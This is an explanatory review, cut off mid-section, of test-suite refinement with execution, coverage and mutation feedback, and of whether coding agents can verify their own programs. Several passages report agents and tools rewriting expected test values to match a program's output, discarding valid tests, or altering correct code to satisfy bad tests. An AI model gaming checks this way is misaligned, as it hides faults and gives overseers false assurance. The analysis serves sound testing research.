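# Refining test suites with execution, coverage and mutation feedback, and whether coding agents can verify themselves this way

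## What a test checks and what it means to refine a test suite

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. Programmers keep these checks in a test suite, which a machine can rerun after every change. Writing a good suite is slow, and for decades researchers have built tools that do part of the work. These tools run the suite, measure what it missed, and write more tests to fill the gap. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and read the results in repeated steps, now do something similar with their own programs. An agent typically writes a program, writes tests for it, runs them, and makes changes until they pass. Whether passing these tests is a reason to trust the program depends a great deal on where the expected results in the tests come from.

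### A test, a specification and a fault at 50

The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) divides an executable test into a setup, an input (or a series of actions) and an oracle. The setup puts the program into a suitable starting state, for instance by filling a database. The oracle supplies the expected result, and may be a person, a specification, another program or a model's guess. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), a study of test code by coding agents, explains that the oracle in an ordinary test is the assertion, the line that compares the program's output with an expected value written into the test. Ideally, that value follows from the specification, which states in words or formal notation what the program should do.

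Take an online shop with one shipping rule. Under the specification, orders of 50 or more ship free and all other orders pay 5. Here is an attempt at the program:

```
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The comparison should be `>=`, because a customer who spends exactly 50 now pays 5 for shipping instead of nothing. A test that an order of 60 costs 0 to ship and a test that an order of 10 costs 5 would both pass.

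They also look thorough by the usual measure. Coverage is the share of a program that a test suite executes. Line coverage divides the lines that ran by all the lines; branch coverage does the same for the outcomes of each decision, here the true and the false side of the `if`. The test at 60 alone runs two of the three lines in the function's body and one of its two branches. Adding the test at 10 brings both figures to 100%. (The two measures can differ. When an `if` has no code of its own for the false case, a suite can run every line without ever taking that branch.)

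Every line and branch has run and every test has passed, but the fault is still there. *FLIMs* (2025), a paper on locating faults, gives the standard explanation, which is that a test must meet four conditions to detect a fault. Execution must reach the faulty code, the code must produce a wrong internal state, that state must carry through to the output, and the oracle must detect it there. Coverage measures only whether execution reached the code. The test at 60 reaches the faulty comparison, but `60 > 50` and `60 >= 50` are both true, so no wrong state is produced. The two comparisons differ only when the total is exactly 50, so tests with orders of 49.99 and 50.01 would also miss the fault.

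A test can also meet all of these conditions except the last. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018), which deals with tests that pass despite running faulty code, notes that most of a program's final state may be wrong while the oracle checks only a part that is right. For example, a test might order 50 worth of goods and then check only the number of items on the receipt. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) gives the extreme case of a test that runs new lines of code and ends by asserting `True`, which raises coverage even though the assertion can never fail. In a subtler Python example from the same paper, a test checks that a new product has an empty list of suppliers by asserting `not locs`. That assertion also holds when the list is missing, which is a bug.

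### The loop, and what a run can establish

To refine a test suite, a person or tool writes tests, runs them, reads some signal from the run, and repairs or adds tests in response. This loop repeats until the signal no longer shows what to change or the budget runs out. Tools differ mostly in which signal they use and how they respond to it.

Running a test can show whether it ran at all, meaning that it built, found the modules it imports and finished. It can also show which code the test reached and whether the result matched the expected one. A tool can check the first two without information about what the program is for. Only the third bears on correctness, and only to the extent that the expected result is itself right. Some tools also run the suite on mutants, which are copies of the program with one small planted fault each, to see which faults the suite misses.

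In the shop example, two tests execute every line, so a tool guided by coverage has nothing left to target, even though the fault remains.

Test failures also need interpretation. If a test stops because of a missing import, the repair is obvious and harmless. If an assertion fails, the fault may lie in the test, the program, the environment or the reading of the requirement, according to Liang and colleagues. They warn in particular about the convenient repair of replacing the expected value with whatever the program just returned. When the purpose is to check the program against a requirement, that edit can hide the violation the test was there to find.

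### The oracle problem

Suppose the tool tries an order of 50 anyway and the program returns 5. The run doesn't show whether 5 is correct, so somebody has to check the specification, if there is one, and work out that the answer should be 0.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 work by William Howden. It notes that nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs automatically had produced many advances, but none that solved the problem of checking the outputs.

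Barr and colleagues formally define an oracle as a partial function that accepts or rejects some sequences of inputs and responses and gives no verdict on others. They compare it with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that is always right. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if it accepts everything that is acceptable. In the shop, an oracle that accepts a fee of 5 on an order of 50 is unsound, and one that rejects a fee of 0 on that order is incomplete. In general, no test oracle can be both sound and complete. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* therefore treats oracles as heuristics, which help people decide but sometimes lead them to the wrong decision.

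Barr and colleagues distinguish oracles based on a formal specification, oracles that testers derive from other material (such as an earlier version of the program), and implicit oracles, which catch behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. When none of these is available, a human has to judge. An implicit oracle would not catch the shop charging somebody 5 too much, because the program doesn't crash.

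*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies and sorts their oracles by what would justify the verdict. Six of its seven categories have counterparts in the older survey. The new one is the language model's own knowledge, with no external document behind it. Just over half of the studies reach a verdict without any specification. A reader can't tell from the test alone which source was used, because a line such as `assert shipping(50) == 0` may encode the shop's written rule or a model's impression of how shops usually behave. Mughal and Bilal present their view of which sources deserve more trust as a conceptual claim, without measured error rates, and they allow that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-checked reference program.

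The easiest way around the problem is to treat the program's current behaviour as correct. A regression test records that behaviour so that later changes to it get noticed. Harman and colleagues, drawing on test generation at Meta, call this a "hardening" test. By their definition, it passes on the current version, and there is some possible next version on which it fails and ought to fail. Much automated test generation produces tests of this kind, and they are useful. But a test that has to pass on the current version cannot catch a fault that is already there, a limitation Harman and colleagues call the Regression Only Trap.

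In the shop example, the tool tries an order of 50, observes 5, and writes a test that expects 5. The test passes. When a programmer later corrects the comparison, the test fails, so the repair looks like a new fault. A test that passes on the faulty program and fails on the corrected one is called a misguided test, and it does more harm than having no test at 50. Meta's defence is to show each generated test to an engineer, who acts as the oracle by deciding whether the test is right to pass. Harman and colleagues reckon that this can take seconds.

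A catching test, by contrast, is meant to fail on a new change if the change is faulty, before it goes live. When the change adds new functionality, there is no old behaviour to copy, so the expected result must come from somewhere else. The failure may also be a false alarm, and Harman and colleagues call a catching test "strong" only when the program really is at fault.

### When one model writes both the code and the test

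A conventional test generator generates tests for a program that somebody else wrote and doesn't change the program, whereas a coding agent can change either the program or the tests.

*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop. The agent writes tests for a function that does not exist yet, then writes the function and runs the tests. If the run fails, a prompt encourages the agent to work out the cause, and the agent may edit the function, the tests or both. If the run succeeds, a prompt suggests strengthening the suite, but the agent may declare itself finished instead. The loop ends when it does so, or after ten rounds. Each round uses the report of the run to turn the current code and tests (C<sub>t</sub>, U<sub>t</sub>) into a new pair (C<sub>t+1</sub>, U<sub>t+1</sub>). The agent never sees the repository's own tests, so it has to decide what results the new tests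 should require from the task and the surrounding code alone.

For a single test at an order of exactly 50, there are four possibilities:

| | The test expects 0 (right) | The test expects 5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **The code returns 0 (right)** | Pass. Code and test are both right. | Fail. The test is wrong, and changing the code to satisfy it would introduce a fault. |
| **The code returns 5 (wrong)** | Fail. The code is wrong, and the test exposes it. | Pass. Code and test are wrong in the same way. |

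The agent sees only "pass" or "fail". A failure prompts it to look for the cause, though it may then change the code when the test is wrong, or the reverse, while a pass gives it no reason to look. The table somewhat understates the problem because it assumes an exact check at the one input where the fault shows. Silva and Perera (2026) point out in *BACE*, a method for evolving code and tests together, that a pass can occur in any of the four combinations. For example, wrong code passes a correct test that never reaches the fault, as with the input 60, and correct code can pass a bad test whose check is trivial.

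Both kinds of test error are common. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four recent models write test suites from the specification alone, then ran the suites against a correct human-written program and against wrong programs for the same request. Depending on the model, the suites accepted the correct program in only 30% to 56% of cases and rejected 13% to 84% of the wrong ones. GLM-5.2's suites rejected the most wrong programs, but they also rejected the correct program more than half the time, so their high detection rate partly reflects a tendency to reject any program. Fable 5's suites accepted the correct program most often but rejected the fewest wrong ones. The detection rates are rough because the wrong programs came from only 7 to 20 repositories per model.

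*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes how an agent can make the same mistake in its code and its tests without cheating or being under pressure to pass. The agent interprets the specification, derives both the program and the tests from that interpretation, and works until they agree. If the interpretation is wrong, the agreement confirms the mistake. For example, a model that takes "50 or more" to mean "more than 50" will write `>`. If it also adds a test at the boundary, it will expect 5 there, so the test will pass despite the error. Sion and April did not observe this in their own experiment. Their agent's programs were correct in every run on the main tasks, but its tests were incomplete.

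The failures that Yu and colleagues recorded are harder to classify. In fewer than 10% of them, the agent had damaged correct code to satisfy a bad test or discarded a valid test to accommodate bad code. Most often, the finished function passed the agent's own tests and failed the repository's hidden ones. That pattern fits a misreading shared by the code and the tests, but it fits equally well a suite like the one that tests 60 and 10, whose expected values are all correct but which never tries 50. Feedback from more runs, more coverage or more planted faults might reveal a missing input, but a wrong expected value is harder to detect because the run has no other standard to compare the program against.

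*TinyMonOS* (2026), which describes an operating system that AI wrote entirely, states that "a coding agent is as strong as the oracles it uses." The agent ran its four scripted oracles 125 times, and 23 runs failed. Some of the checks compared the system's output with an expected text, which required the agent itself to know the right answer in advance. This raises the question of whether feedback from execution, coverage and planted faults can make an agent a reliable judge of its own programs when the same model supplies the code and the expected results, or whether some part of the oracle has to come from outside.

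## Refining tests with execution and coverage feedback

Test generators used feedback from their own runs long before they used language models. Most of the ideas in current feedback loops come from three older designs, none of which requires information about the program's purpose.

### The older loops

Randoop (2007) generates Java tests using feedback-directed random testing. It keeps a pool of short call sequences that have run without errors. At each step it picks a random method, takes the arguments from values that earlier sequences produced, appends the call to those sequences and runs the result. If the new sequence breaks a general rule, such as that every object equals itself, Randoop reports a likely fault. If it stops with an ordinary exception, Randoop doesn't build on it. Otherwise the sequence joins the pool and can be extended. Without this feedback, random generation spends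 much of its time extending sequences that failed early on.

EvoSuite, also for Java, treats test generation as a search. It starts with random test suites, scores them, keeps the better ones, and makes new suites by swapping tests between them and altering calls and values. The score has to be finer than "covered or not covered", because most small changes leave coverage exactly where it was. EvoSuite therefore uses the branch distance, which measures how far a condition was from going the other way. For the shop's condition `total > 50`, with whole amounts, the distance from the true outcome is

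d = 50 − total + 1 if total ≤ 50, and d = 0 otherwise.

An order of 10 gives a distance of 41 and an order of 40 gives 11. Both orders take the same branch, but the search ranks 40 higher because it is closer to taking the other one. EvoSuite rescales each distance d to d/(d+1), so that no single condition dominates, and adds the results over all branches. In the shop example, the distance falls to 1 at an order of 50 and to 0 at 51, where the search has nothing left to improve. The search may well have run 50, the one input that triggers the bug, and dropped it because it covers no new branch.

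AFL is a fuzzer, a program that feeds altered inputs to another program to make it crash. It picks a file from a queue of samples, flips some bits or splices in a piece of another file, runs the program, and records which jumps between blocks of code the run made. If the altered file caused a new jump, AFL adds it to the queue to be altered further, and otherwise discards it. A file that gets past one more check in a parser becomes the starting point for getting past the next. AFL sets aside any input that crashes or hangs the program, using crashes and hangs as an implicit oracle of the kind Barr and colleagues describe.

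Such searches progress quickly at first and then slow down sharply. *Advancing Code Coverage* (2024) found that Pynguin, a search-based test generator for Python, covered 44.77% of branches on average in the first 2.57 minutes, but only 48.80% after another 17.43 minutes. Branch distance helps little when a condition is a function that returns only true or false, because every failing input then gets the same distance.

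### Asking a model for the missing tests

CodaMosa, from 2023, keeps the search and calls a language model only when coverage stalls. According to *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026), it then asks the model Codex for tests of the functions that Pynguin has covered poorly, and feeds those tests back into the search. A model can guess, for example, that a function needs a well-formed date, which random changes to a string would take a very long time to produce.

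Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger (2024), in *CoverUp*, dropped the search and built the whole loop around the model. In outline, CoverUp works as follows:

```
measure the coverage of the existing suite, if any
for each function or class with uncovered lines or branches:
    send the model its code, the list of gaps, and a request for tests
    repeat for at most three answers:
        run the new tests several times and measure coverage
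        if a test fails or stops with an error:
            send back the error message and ask for a correction
        else if coverage has not risen:
            send back the remaining gaps and ask for a change
        else:
            save the tests and leave this inner loop
check that the enlarged suite works as a whole
start again from the top, if wanted
```

CoverUp's first prompt contains a short excerpt, usually one function, with the uncovered lines numbered and a sentence such as "when tested, line 19 does not execute". The model can also call a lookup function that returns the definition of any name in the excerpt. CoverUp runs each test more than once to expose tests that pass only sometimes. The final check deals with tests that pass alone but break others, for instance by deleting a global constant while trying to clean up.

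Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger compared CoverUp with CodaMosa on about 100,000 lines from open-source Python projects, code on which Pynguin does poorly. Both tools used GPT-4o. CoverUp covered 60% of lines and branches, compared with 45% for CodaMosa and 34% for GPT-4o when it was asked once for tests of everything and given no feedback. CoverUp took 4 hours and CodaMosa 71, but CoverUp sent its requests in parallel, while CodaMosa worked through the modules one at a time for ten minutes each. CoverUp cost $399 and CodaMosa $265.

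### Errors matter more than gaps

About 60% of CoverUp's successful tests came from the first prompt, 27% from the second and 12% from the third. These figures don't show which kind of follow-up prompt was responsible for the later successes, so Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger disabled parts of the tool one at a time. Overall coverage fell by 16 percentage points without error messages, by 7 without the extra context (the import statements and the lookup function), and by only 1.5 without the descriptions of the coverage gaps.

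*YATE* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in Java. YATE first has the model plan which tests would cover all the code, then write them. If the tests don't compile, YATE adds missing imports and looks up the constructors and methods that the tests misuse. Next it repairs failing assertions. Finally, it lists the uncovered branches and asks once for more tests. In experiments with GPT-4o-mini on 393 classes from six projects, the full system covered 52.3% of branches on average.

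| Part of the tool removed or weakened | Coverage lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| CoverUp: error messages | 16.0 |
| CoverUp: code context | 7.0 |
| CoverUp: descriptions of the gaps | 1.5 |
| YATE: planning before writing | 15.1 |
| YATE: repair of compilation errors | 15.1 |
| YATE: repair of failing assertions | 13.1 |
| YATE: request to cover missed branches | 5.4 |

(The CoverUp rows count lines and branches together, and the YATE rows count branches.)

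The difference in YATE is more striking than it looks in the table, because in the two weakened repair steps the model still received the raw error log, up to five times. It lacked only YATE's additional information, such as how to construct an object that the test needs. Completely removing the request to cover missed branches still had a smaller effect. Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that coverage feedback on its own can mislead a model about why code remains uncovered. This seems right. If a test failed to compile because it passed the wrong kind of object, telling the model that line 40 did not run is accurate but doesn't help.

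But neither experiment shows that measuring coverage is pointless. The weakened CoverUp presumably still used coverage to choose which functions to ask about, since it lacked only the descriptions and the follow-ups on gaps. It also needed 11,222 test functions, against the complete tool's 7,366, to reach nearly the same coverage. By its third pass over the code, only 12% of its new test functions increased coverage, against 67% for the complete tool. YATE's coverage step had less room to help because it runs last and works only on what the earlier steps left uncovered.

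Rankings of the tools don't carry over well from one paper to another. When Konstantinou and colleagues ran an existing Java implementation of CoverUp's approach, it covered 39% of lines, while their plain baseline, which prompted for one method at a time and gave only error logs as feedback, covered 50%. The Python study had found the opposite ranking.

### The coverage plateau

Coverage gains also slow down in loops built around a model. *TestWeaver* (Le, Van and colleagues, 2026) calls this the coverage plateau and gives two causes. The first is that models are poor at predicting what a program will do when it runs. In the paper's example, GPT-4o had to find a list of numbers that would take a 30-line function to one particular line. It miscounted a running total and predicted the wrong branch, so its list did not reach the line. The second cause is what the paper calls passive feedback.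 CoverUp's follow-up lists every line in the excerpt that is still uncovered, including lines that no single test could reach together, and the model has to guess again.

TestWeaver targets one uncovered line at a time. It computes a backward slice, which keeps only the statements that can affect whether that line runs. On one 30-line function, chosen as an illustration, GPT-4o hit the target line in 9 of 100 attempts with the full code and in all 100 with the slice. The gain across the whole benchmark was smaller, at 4 percentage points of line coverage.

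If six attempts with the slice fail, TestWeaver looks for the existing test that came closest. For a test T and a target line l, it takes the conditions that control l, keeps those that T executed, and finds the smallest distance in the source file:

closeness(T, l) = min |c − l|, over the conditions c that control l and that T executed.

The test with the smallest value wins. TestWeaver runs it and writes the values it observed into the code as comments. In the shop, with an order of 10 as the closest test and free shipping as the target, the model would receive something like this:

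```
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:     # (1) total = 10
        return 0       # target line
```

The model no longer has to simulate the run to determine which condition failed and by how much. This information is similar to EvoSuite's branch distance, but the model uses it to propose a new input, whereas EvoSuite makes random changes and compares scores.

Le and colleagues tested TestWeaver on CodaMosa's benchmark, running every tool with the same DeepSeek model. TestWeaver covered 68% of lines, CoverUp 61% and CodaMosa 46%. (The line figures are safer than the branch figures because the paper gives TestWeaver's branch coverage as 54% in one place and 62% in another.) CoverUp reached 61% after 26 minutes, at a cost of about $4, and gained nothing from another four hours and $44. After 26 minutes, TestWeaver had covered 62% of lines for slightly less money. It reached 68% after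 2.13 hours, at a total cost of almost $19.

On one module of more than 550 lines, 69 of CoverUp's 120 prompts covered no new lines, including 30 in a row. Its line coverage stayed at 63% after the 98th prompt. TestWeaver didn't pass 63% until the 112th prompt, so CoverUp must have been ahead for a while, but TestWeaver reached 75% by the 120th.

Choosing the closest test helps somewhat. Line coverage was 65% with one random test instead, 64% with five random tests, and 63% without the runtime values. Most of the benefit may therefore come from showing the model any real run.

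*Refining LLM-based Directed Test Input Generation via Runtime Value Feedback* (Han and Hong, 2026) presents ReDig, a tool for C and C++ programs that lets the model choose which runtime values to inspect. When an input misses its target line, ReDig asks the model for up to five places in the code and an expression to inspect at each. It then runs the program under a debugger, records the values and sends them back to the model with a request for a better input.

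One target was in Poppler, a library that displays PDF files. None of the first five inputs got past a check at the top of the function. The model used the debugger to inspect three values there, and one of them, a text length, was zero. The second input of the next batch passed the check but failed at a later condition, where the debugger showed that a variable for the previous combining character was zero. The third input after that reached the target.

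ReDig reached three of four such targets. Han and Hong also had it reproduce known crashes from security reports, and it succeeded in 24 of 59 cases. In 17 of the 24, though, the first batch of inputs was enough and the feedback played no part. The other seven look more promising, because DrillAgent, an earlier agent for the same job, had failed on six of them. But DrillAgent used different models and a smaller budget, and ReDig had no control run that got the same number of extra attempts without the runtime values. Some of the seven may simply have needed more tries. (A later section describes an experiment that tests feedback against a placebo.)

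Switching to a stronger model can raise coverage more than giving the model better guidance. *NeuroTestGen* (Zhang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) adds a constraint solver, a program that calculates which numbers satisfy a set of conditions, to a loop for Java, and compares the result with Panta, which already shows the model uncovered paths. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, average line coverage was 70.9% for Panta and 75.9% for the new tool. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 91.7% and 92.9%. Changing the model therefore raised Panta's coverage by about 21 points, while the solver added 5 points with the weaker model and about 1 with the stronger. CoverUp, YATE and TestWeaver got the results above with models from 2024 and early 2025, so their advantages over plain prompting may well be smaller now.

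### What coverage is worth as a target

All of this effort goes into raising coverage. Tests can't reveal faults in code they never run, so low coverage is a bad sign. It is harder to tell whether a test suite with high coverage is good at finding faults.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew random subsets of the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. They made 31,000 suites in all, with 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on. They measured each suite's coverage and its effectiveness, meaning the share of mutants it detected. They compared the two with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when both measures rank the suites in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

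The correlation (τ) between coverage and mutant detection was between 0.79 and 0.95 when suites of all sizes were mixed together. But larger suites both cover more code and detect more mutants, so size alone could produce a high correlation. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was always lower. It dropped to essentially zero for the date library Joda Time, but stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for the Microsoft document library Apache POI, which is high enough to be of some use. Stricter kinds of coverage, including one close to what aviation rules require for the most critical software, predicted effectiveness no better than counting executed statements.

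They also calculated a second score, the share of mutants a suite detected among those in code it ran. This score measures how well a suite checks the code it runs, without giving it an advantage for running more code. With suite size held fixed, the score generally had only a low correlation with coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find parts of a program that lack tests, and advise against making a fixed percentage the goal.

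Another paper at the same conference seemed to contradict them. Gopinath and colleagues compared about 250 Java projects and found that statement coverage strongly predicted mutant detection, and that adding test suite size to their model did not improve it. The two studies addressed somewhat different questions, since the first compared many suites for the same program and Gopinath's compared different programs, each with its own suite.

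Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues tried to settle the matter in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They argue that size is not a confounding variable (an outside cause of both coverage and fault detection) and that experimenters should not hold it fixed. Developers write a test for each function or use case, so coverage and size grow together, whereas an experiment that fixes size might draw 100 tests at random. An earlier study they cite found that large suites with low coverage and small suites with high coverage are rare in practice. In their own data on 231 real faults, suites with higher coverage were larger and more likely to detect the fault.

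The objection undermines the inference from "the correlation vanishes at equal size" to "coverage doesn't matter". I don't think it fully vindicates coverage, though, because two suites with the same coverage can still differ greatly in what they catch.

The 2014 experiment also has limits. It used only mutants as faults, and it counted any mutant that the full suite missed as harmless, up to 35% of them in one program. Few of its suites had very high coverage, the range where some older studies had found that coverage begins to matter. Its suites were also drawn at random from tests that people had already written, so it did not test a loop like CoverUp's, which aims each new test at a gap in coverage. For such a loop, the safest conclusion is that coverage is a good guide to where the next test should go but a poor one for deciding when to stop.

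### Why these tools cannot find a fault that is already there

CoverUp saves a test only if it passes. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger explain that test generators of this kind generally assume the source code is correct and are meant to catch future mistakes. When a test fails, CoverUp prompts the model to modify the test.

Two cases from the CoverUp paper show the effect of that assumption. In the first, a program picks a random blood type and the model's test checks that it is on a list of valid ones. The model had written 0+ and 0- with a zero where the program uses the letter O, so the test failed occasionally. The test was wrong, and correcting it was the proper response. In the second, the model's test required a piece of placeholder text to have length 11 after the spaces around it were removed, but the program returned 13. CoverUp sent back the error with the same instruction, and the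 model produced a test that passed. The developers may have intended 13, but nothing in the loop checks this, and the exchange would have gone the same way if 13 had been a fault.

YATE turns the assumption into a rule. If an assertion expects one number and the program returns another, YATE puts the program's number into the test. If an assertion expects "true" and gets "false", YATE reverses it. If the program throws an exception, YATE usually changes the test to expect that exception. Konstantinou and colleagues point out that EvoSuite also sets its assertions from observed behaviour, and that this makes sense in regression testing. The rule also raises the pass rate considerably. For tests written class by class, the share that passed rose from 51% with the plain baseline to 90% with YATE, while the share that compiled rose only from 89% to 95%.

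Both tools therefore fall into the Regression Only Trap that Harman and colleagues describe. More rounds and more coverage don't help them find existing faults, because they reject or rewrite every test that would expose one.

In the shop example, the model might read "50 or more" somewhere and write `assert shipping(50) == 0`, the one test that finds the fault. The code returns 5, the tool reports an error in the test, and the obvious correction is to change the expected value to 5. The feedback has then turned a correct test into a misguided one, whereas the correct test might have survived in a loop without feedback.

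Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests does not necessarily help. Liang and colleagues note that if a tool describes a function based on faulty code, and a second model writes tests from that description alone, the expected results still come from the faulty code. Coverage feedback can also supply inputs for what they call conformance testing, which checks whether the program meets an external requirement, but the expected results must then come from that requirement.

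Crashes are the main exception, since an implicit oracle is enough to catch them. AFL can therefore find existing faults, and ReDig can confirm that it has reproduced a crash, without anyone stating an expected output. Another approach is to report possible faults in uncovered code instead of generating tests for it. IssueSpecter, the tool in *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments*, has a model look for these faults and write a report with a severity rating and steps to reproduce the fault. A developer can then compare the report with the program's intended behaviour, whereas a test that has to pass would have recorded the fault as correct behaviour.

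## Refining tests with planted faults

In the shop example, mutation testing gives a tool a reason to try an order of exactly 50, which coverage does not. The tool makes many copies of the program, plants one small fault in each, and runs the test suite on every copy. If all the tests still pass on a copy, the suite would probably also miss a real fault of the same kind in the same place.

### Mutants and the mutation score

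A mutation operator is a rule for planting a fault, such as replacing one comparison with another, changing a number or deleting a statement. Each altered copy is a mutant. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, and a mutant that no test kills survives. Here are five mutants of the shipping function, with the results of the two tests:

| Change to the program | Order of 60 (expects 0) | Order of 10 (expects 5) | Mutant |
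|---|---|---|---|
| `> 50` becomes `< 50` | fails | fails | killed |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | fails | passes | killed |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | passes | fails | killed |
| `> 50` becomes `> 51` | passes | passes | survives |
| `> 50` becomes `>= 50` | passes | passes | survives |

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills:

mutation score = killed mutants / all mutants = 3/5 = 60%.

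The same suite has 100% coverage. Its mutation score is lower because a test kills a mutant only if it meets all four conditions for detecting a fault, and reaching the code is only the first. For example, a test that ends by asserting `True` kills only mutants that crash.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. *Lecture 2*, a set of class notes on mutation testing, gives the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, `a` if `a < b` and `b` otherwise. Changing `<` to `<=` affects which branch runs only when the numbers are equal, and then both branches return the same value. No algorithm can identify all such equivalent mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. At those rates, a suite that killed every other mutant would score only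 80% to 95% unless someone removed the equivalent ones first.

Planted faults are useful for refining tests only if tests that catch them also tend to catch real faults. The method relies on two assumptions to make that link. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct code, so a real fault is usually a small departure from a correct program. The coupling effect is that tests sensitive enough to catch small faults also catch bigger ones. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) calls a complex fault "coupled" to a group of simpler ones when any test that catches the whole group catches the complex fault as well.

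### When the mutant is the correct program

Two mutants of the shipping function survived. A test with an order of 51 kills the `> 51` mutant, because the original charges 0 for shipping and the mutant charges 5. The original's result is correct here, so a tool can safely use it as the test's expected result.

The mutant with `>=` is different, because it is the correct program. The loop has only the information that this mutant survived, so it asks for a test that separates it from the original. That test has to use an order of 50, for which the original returns 5 and the mutant 0. What happens next depends on the source of the expected result:

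| Source of the expected result | Test at 50 | On the original | On the mutant | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code | expects 5 | passes | fails | Kills the mutant and locks in the fault |
| The specification | expects 0 | fails | passes | Exposes the fault |

The misguided test raises the mutation score from 60% to 80%. The correct test adds nothing, because a test can kill a mutant only if it passes on the original program. A tool that maximises the score will therefore keep the misguided test and rewrite or discard the correct one. This may not be unusual. If the competent programmer hypothesis holds, many faulty programs are one small change away from being right, and that change may well be among the mutants.

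Mutation feedback was still useful here because, unlike coverage feedback, it revealed the one input on which the two programs disagree. Anyone with the shop's written rule could then tell which output is right, but generating more mutants would not help them decide.

### Showing the model what survived

In *Effective Test Generation Using Pre-trained Large Language Models and Mutation Testing*, Moradi Dakhel, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) built the first loop of this kind around a language model. Their tool, MuTAP, prompts the model to write tests for a Python function without describing the function's purpose. It repairs syntax errors in the tests, creates mutants of the function with a standard tool and runs the tests on them. If any mutants survive, MuTAP adds one to the prompt, along with the existing tests, and prompts the model for more. It continues until no mutant survives or it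 has included every survivor in a prompt.

In one example, the function checks whether three numbers are all integers and whether one of them is the sum of the other two. The model's first tests killed 6 of 10 mutants. One surviving mutant had a fault in the check on the middle number, and no test had a middle number equal to the sum of the other two. When given that mutant, the model wrote a test that did. The final suite killed 9 of the 10 mutants, while Pynguin's suite killed 4.

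MuTAP's average mutation score was 93.57% across 164 short programs. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues also ran its tests on 1,710 faulty programs written by people, mostly to see whether the gain carried over to real mistakes. MuTAP detected up to 468 more of these programs than the other methods, including 79 that no other method caught.

Before it creates any mutants, however, MuTAP does what it calls "intended behavior repair". It runs the function on each test's input and, if the output differs from the expected result, replaces the expected result with the output. Otherwise, an assertion that was wrong from the start would fail on the mutants too and look like a kill. But the step assumes that the function is correct. In the shop, it would change `assert shipping(50) == 0` to expect 5 and then count the correct program as a killed mutant. The tests that caught people's mistakes must therefore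 have come from a different version of each program, since a test that copies a program's output will pass on that program.

In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that MuTAP shows the model one mutant at a time and ignores mutants in code that the tests never reached. Their Java tool, MUTGEN, puts all surviving and unreached mutants in the prompt, each with its line number and the change made. It then repairs failing tests, keeps the ones that pass, and repeats until the score stops rising.

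One of their examples is a function that checks dates. A mutant changes `day < 1` to `day <= 1`, so it rejects the first of the month. Only a test of day 1 kills this mutant, but models tend to test day 0, which both versions reject, and days from 2 upwards, which both accept. On another function, the model's tests reached 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of 4%. MUTGEN reached mutation scores of 89.5% and 89.1% on two sets of short programs.

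MUTGEN also replaces the comments in the code with a summary that the model writes. Wang and colleagues found that comments such as "You have to write a function" could mislead the model into reimplementing the function instead of testing it. But the comments in the date example also listed the rules for a valid date, so they were the closest thing to a specification.

Kiele and colleagues mention a related approach, scientific debugging, in which the model forms hypotheses about how to kill a particular mutant. The model predicts which input will separate the mutant from the original, writes a test, reads the result and revises its prediction, for up to ten rounds per mutant. In experiments on Python code, scientific debugging achieved higher branch coverage and mutation scores than Pynguin. But a simpler loop that asked again after each failure did about as well, so the extra attempts probably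 mattered more than the explicit hypotheses. A single prompt gave better value for money. Scientific debugging also labelled more mutants as equivalent when it found no test for them, which is risky because failing to find a test is weak evidence that none exists.

### Letting a model plant the faults

The mutants in MuTAP and MUTGEN come from fixed rules. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, had a model write them instead. (Meta also uses model-written mutants, as a later section describes.) Their system, AdverTest, has one agent that writes tests and another that writes mutants, and works as follows:

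```
one agent writes tests; the other writes one-line mutants
repeat for a set number of rounds:
    run the tests on all the mutants
    test agent: write a test for each surviving mutant
    mutant agent: write new mutants on lines where mutants
                  survived and on lines no test has run
run the tests on the mutants once more
test agent: write tests for the remaining survivors
```

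The mutant agent changes only one line at a time, on the assumption that tests that catch small faults will also catch larger ones. The test agent always goes last so that it can respond to the final batch of mutants.

With the model DeepSeek-v3.2, AdverTest detected 66.63% of 200 real faults from Defects4J, a standard collection of faults in Java projects. HITS, the best earlier tool based on a language model, detected 61.38%. EvoSuite detected 44.36%, although it covered slightly more code than AdverTest. On 47 faults from a newer collection, AdverTest detected only two more than HITS. With a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, AdverTest detected 57% of the Defects4J faults and HITS detected 34%.

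Chang and colleagues then used the weaker model to test what each part of the system contributed, on a sample of 50 faults:

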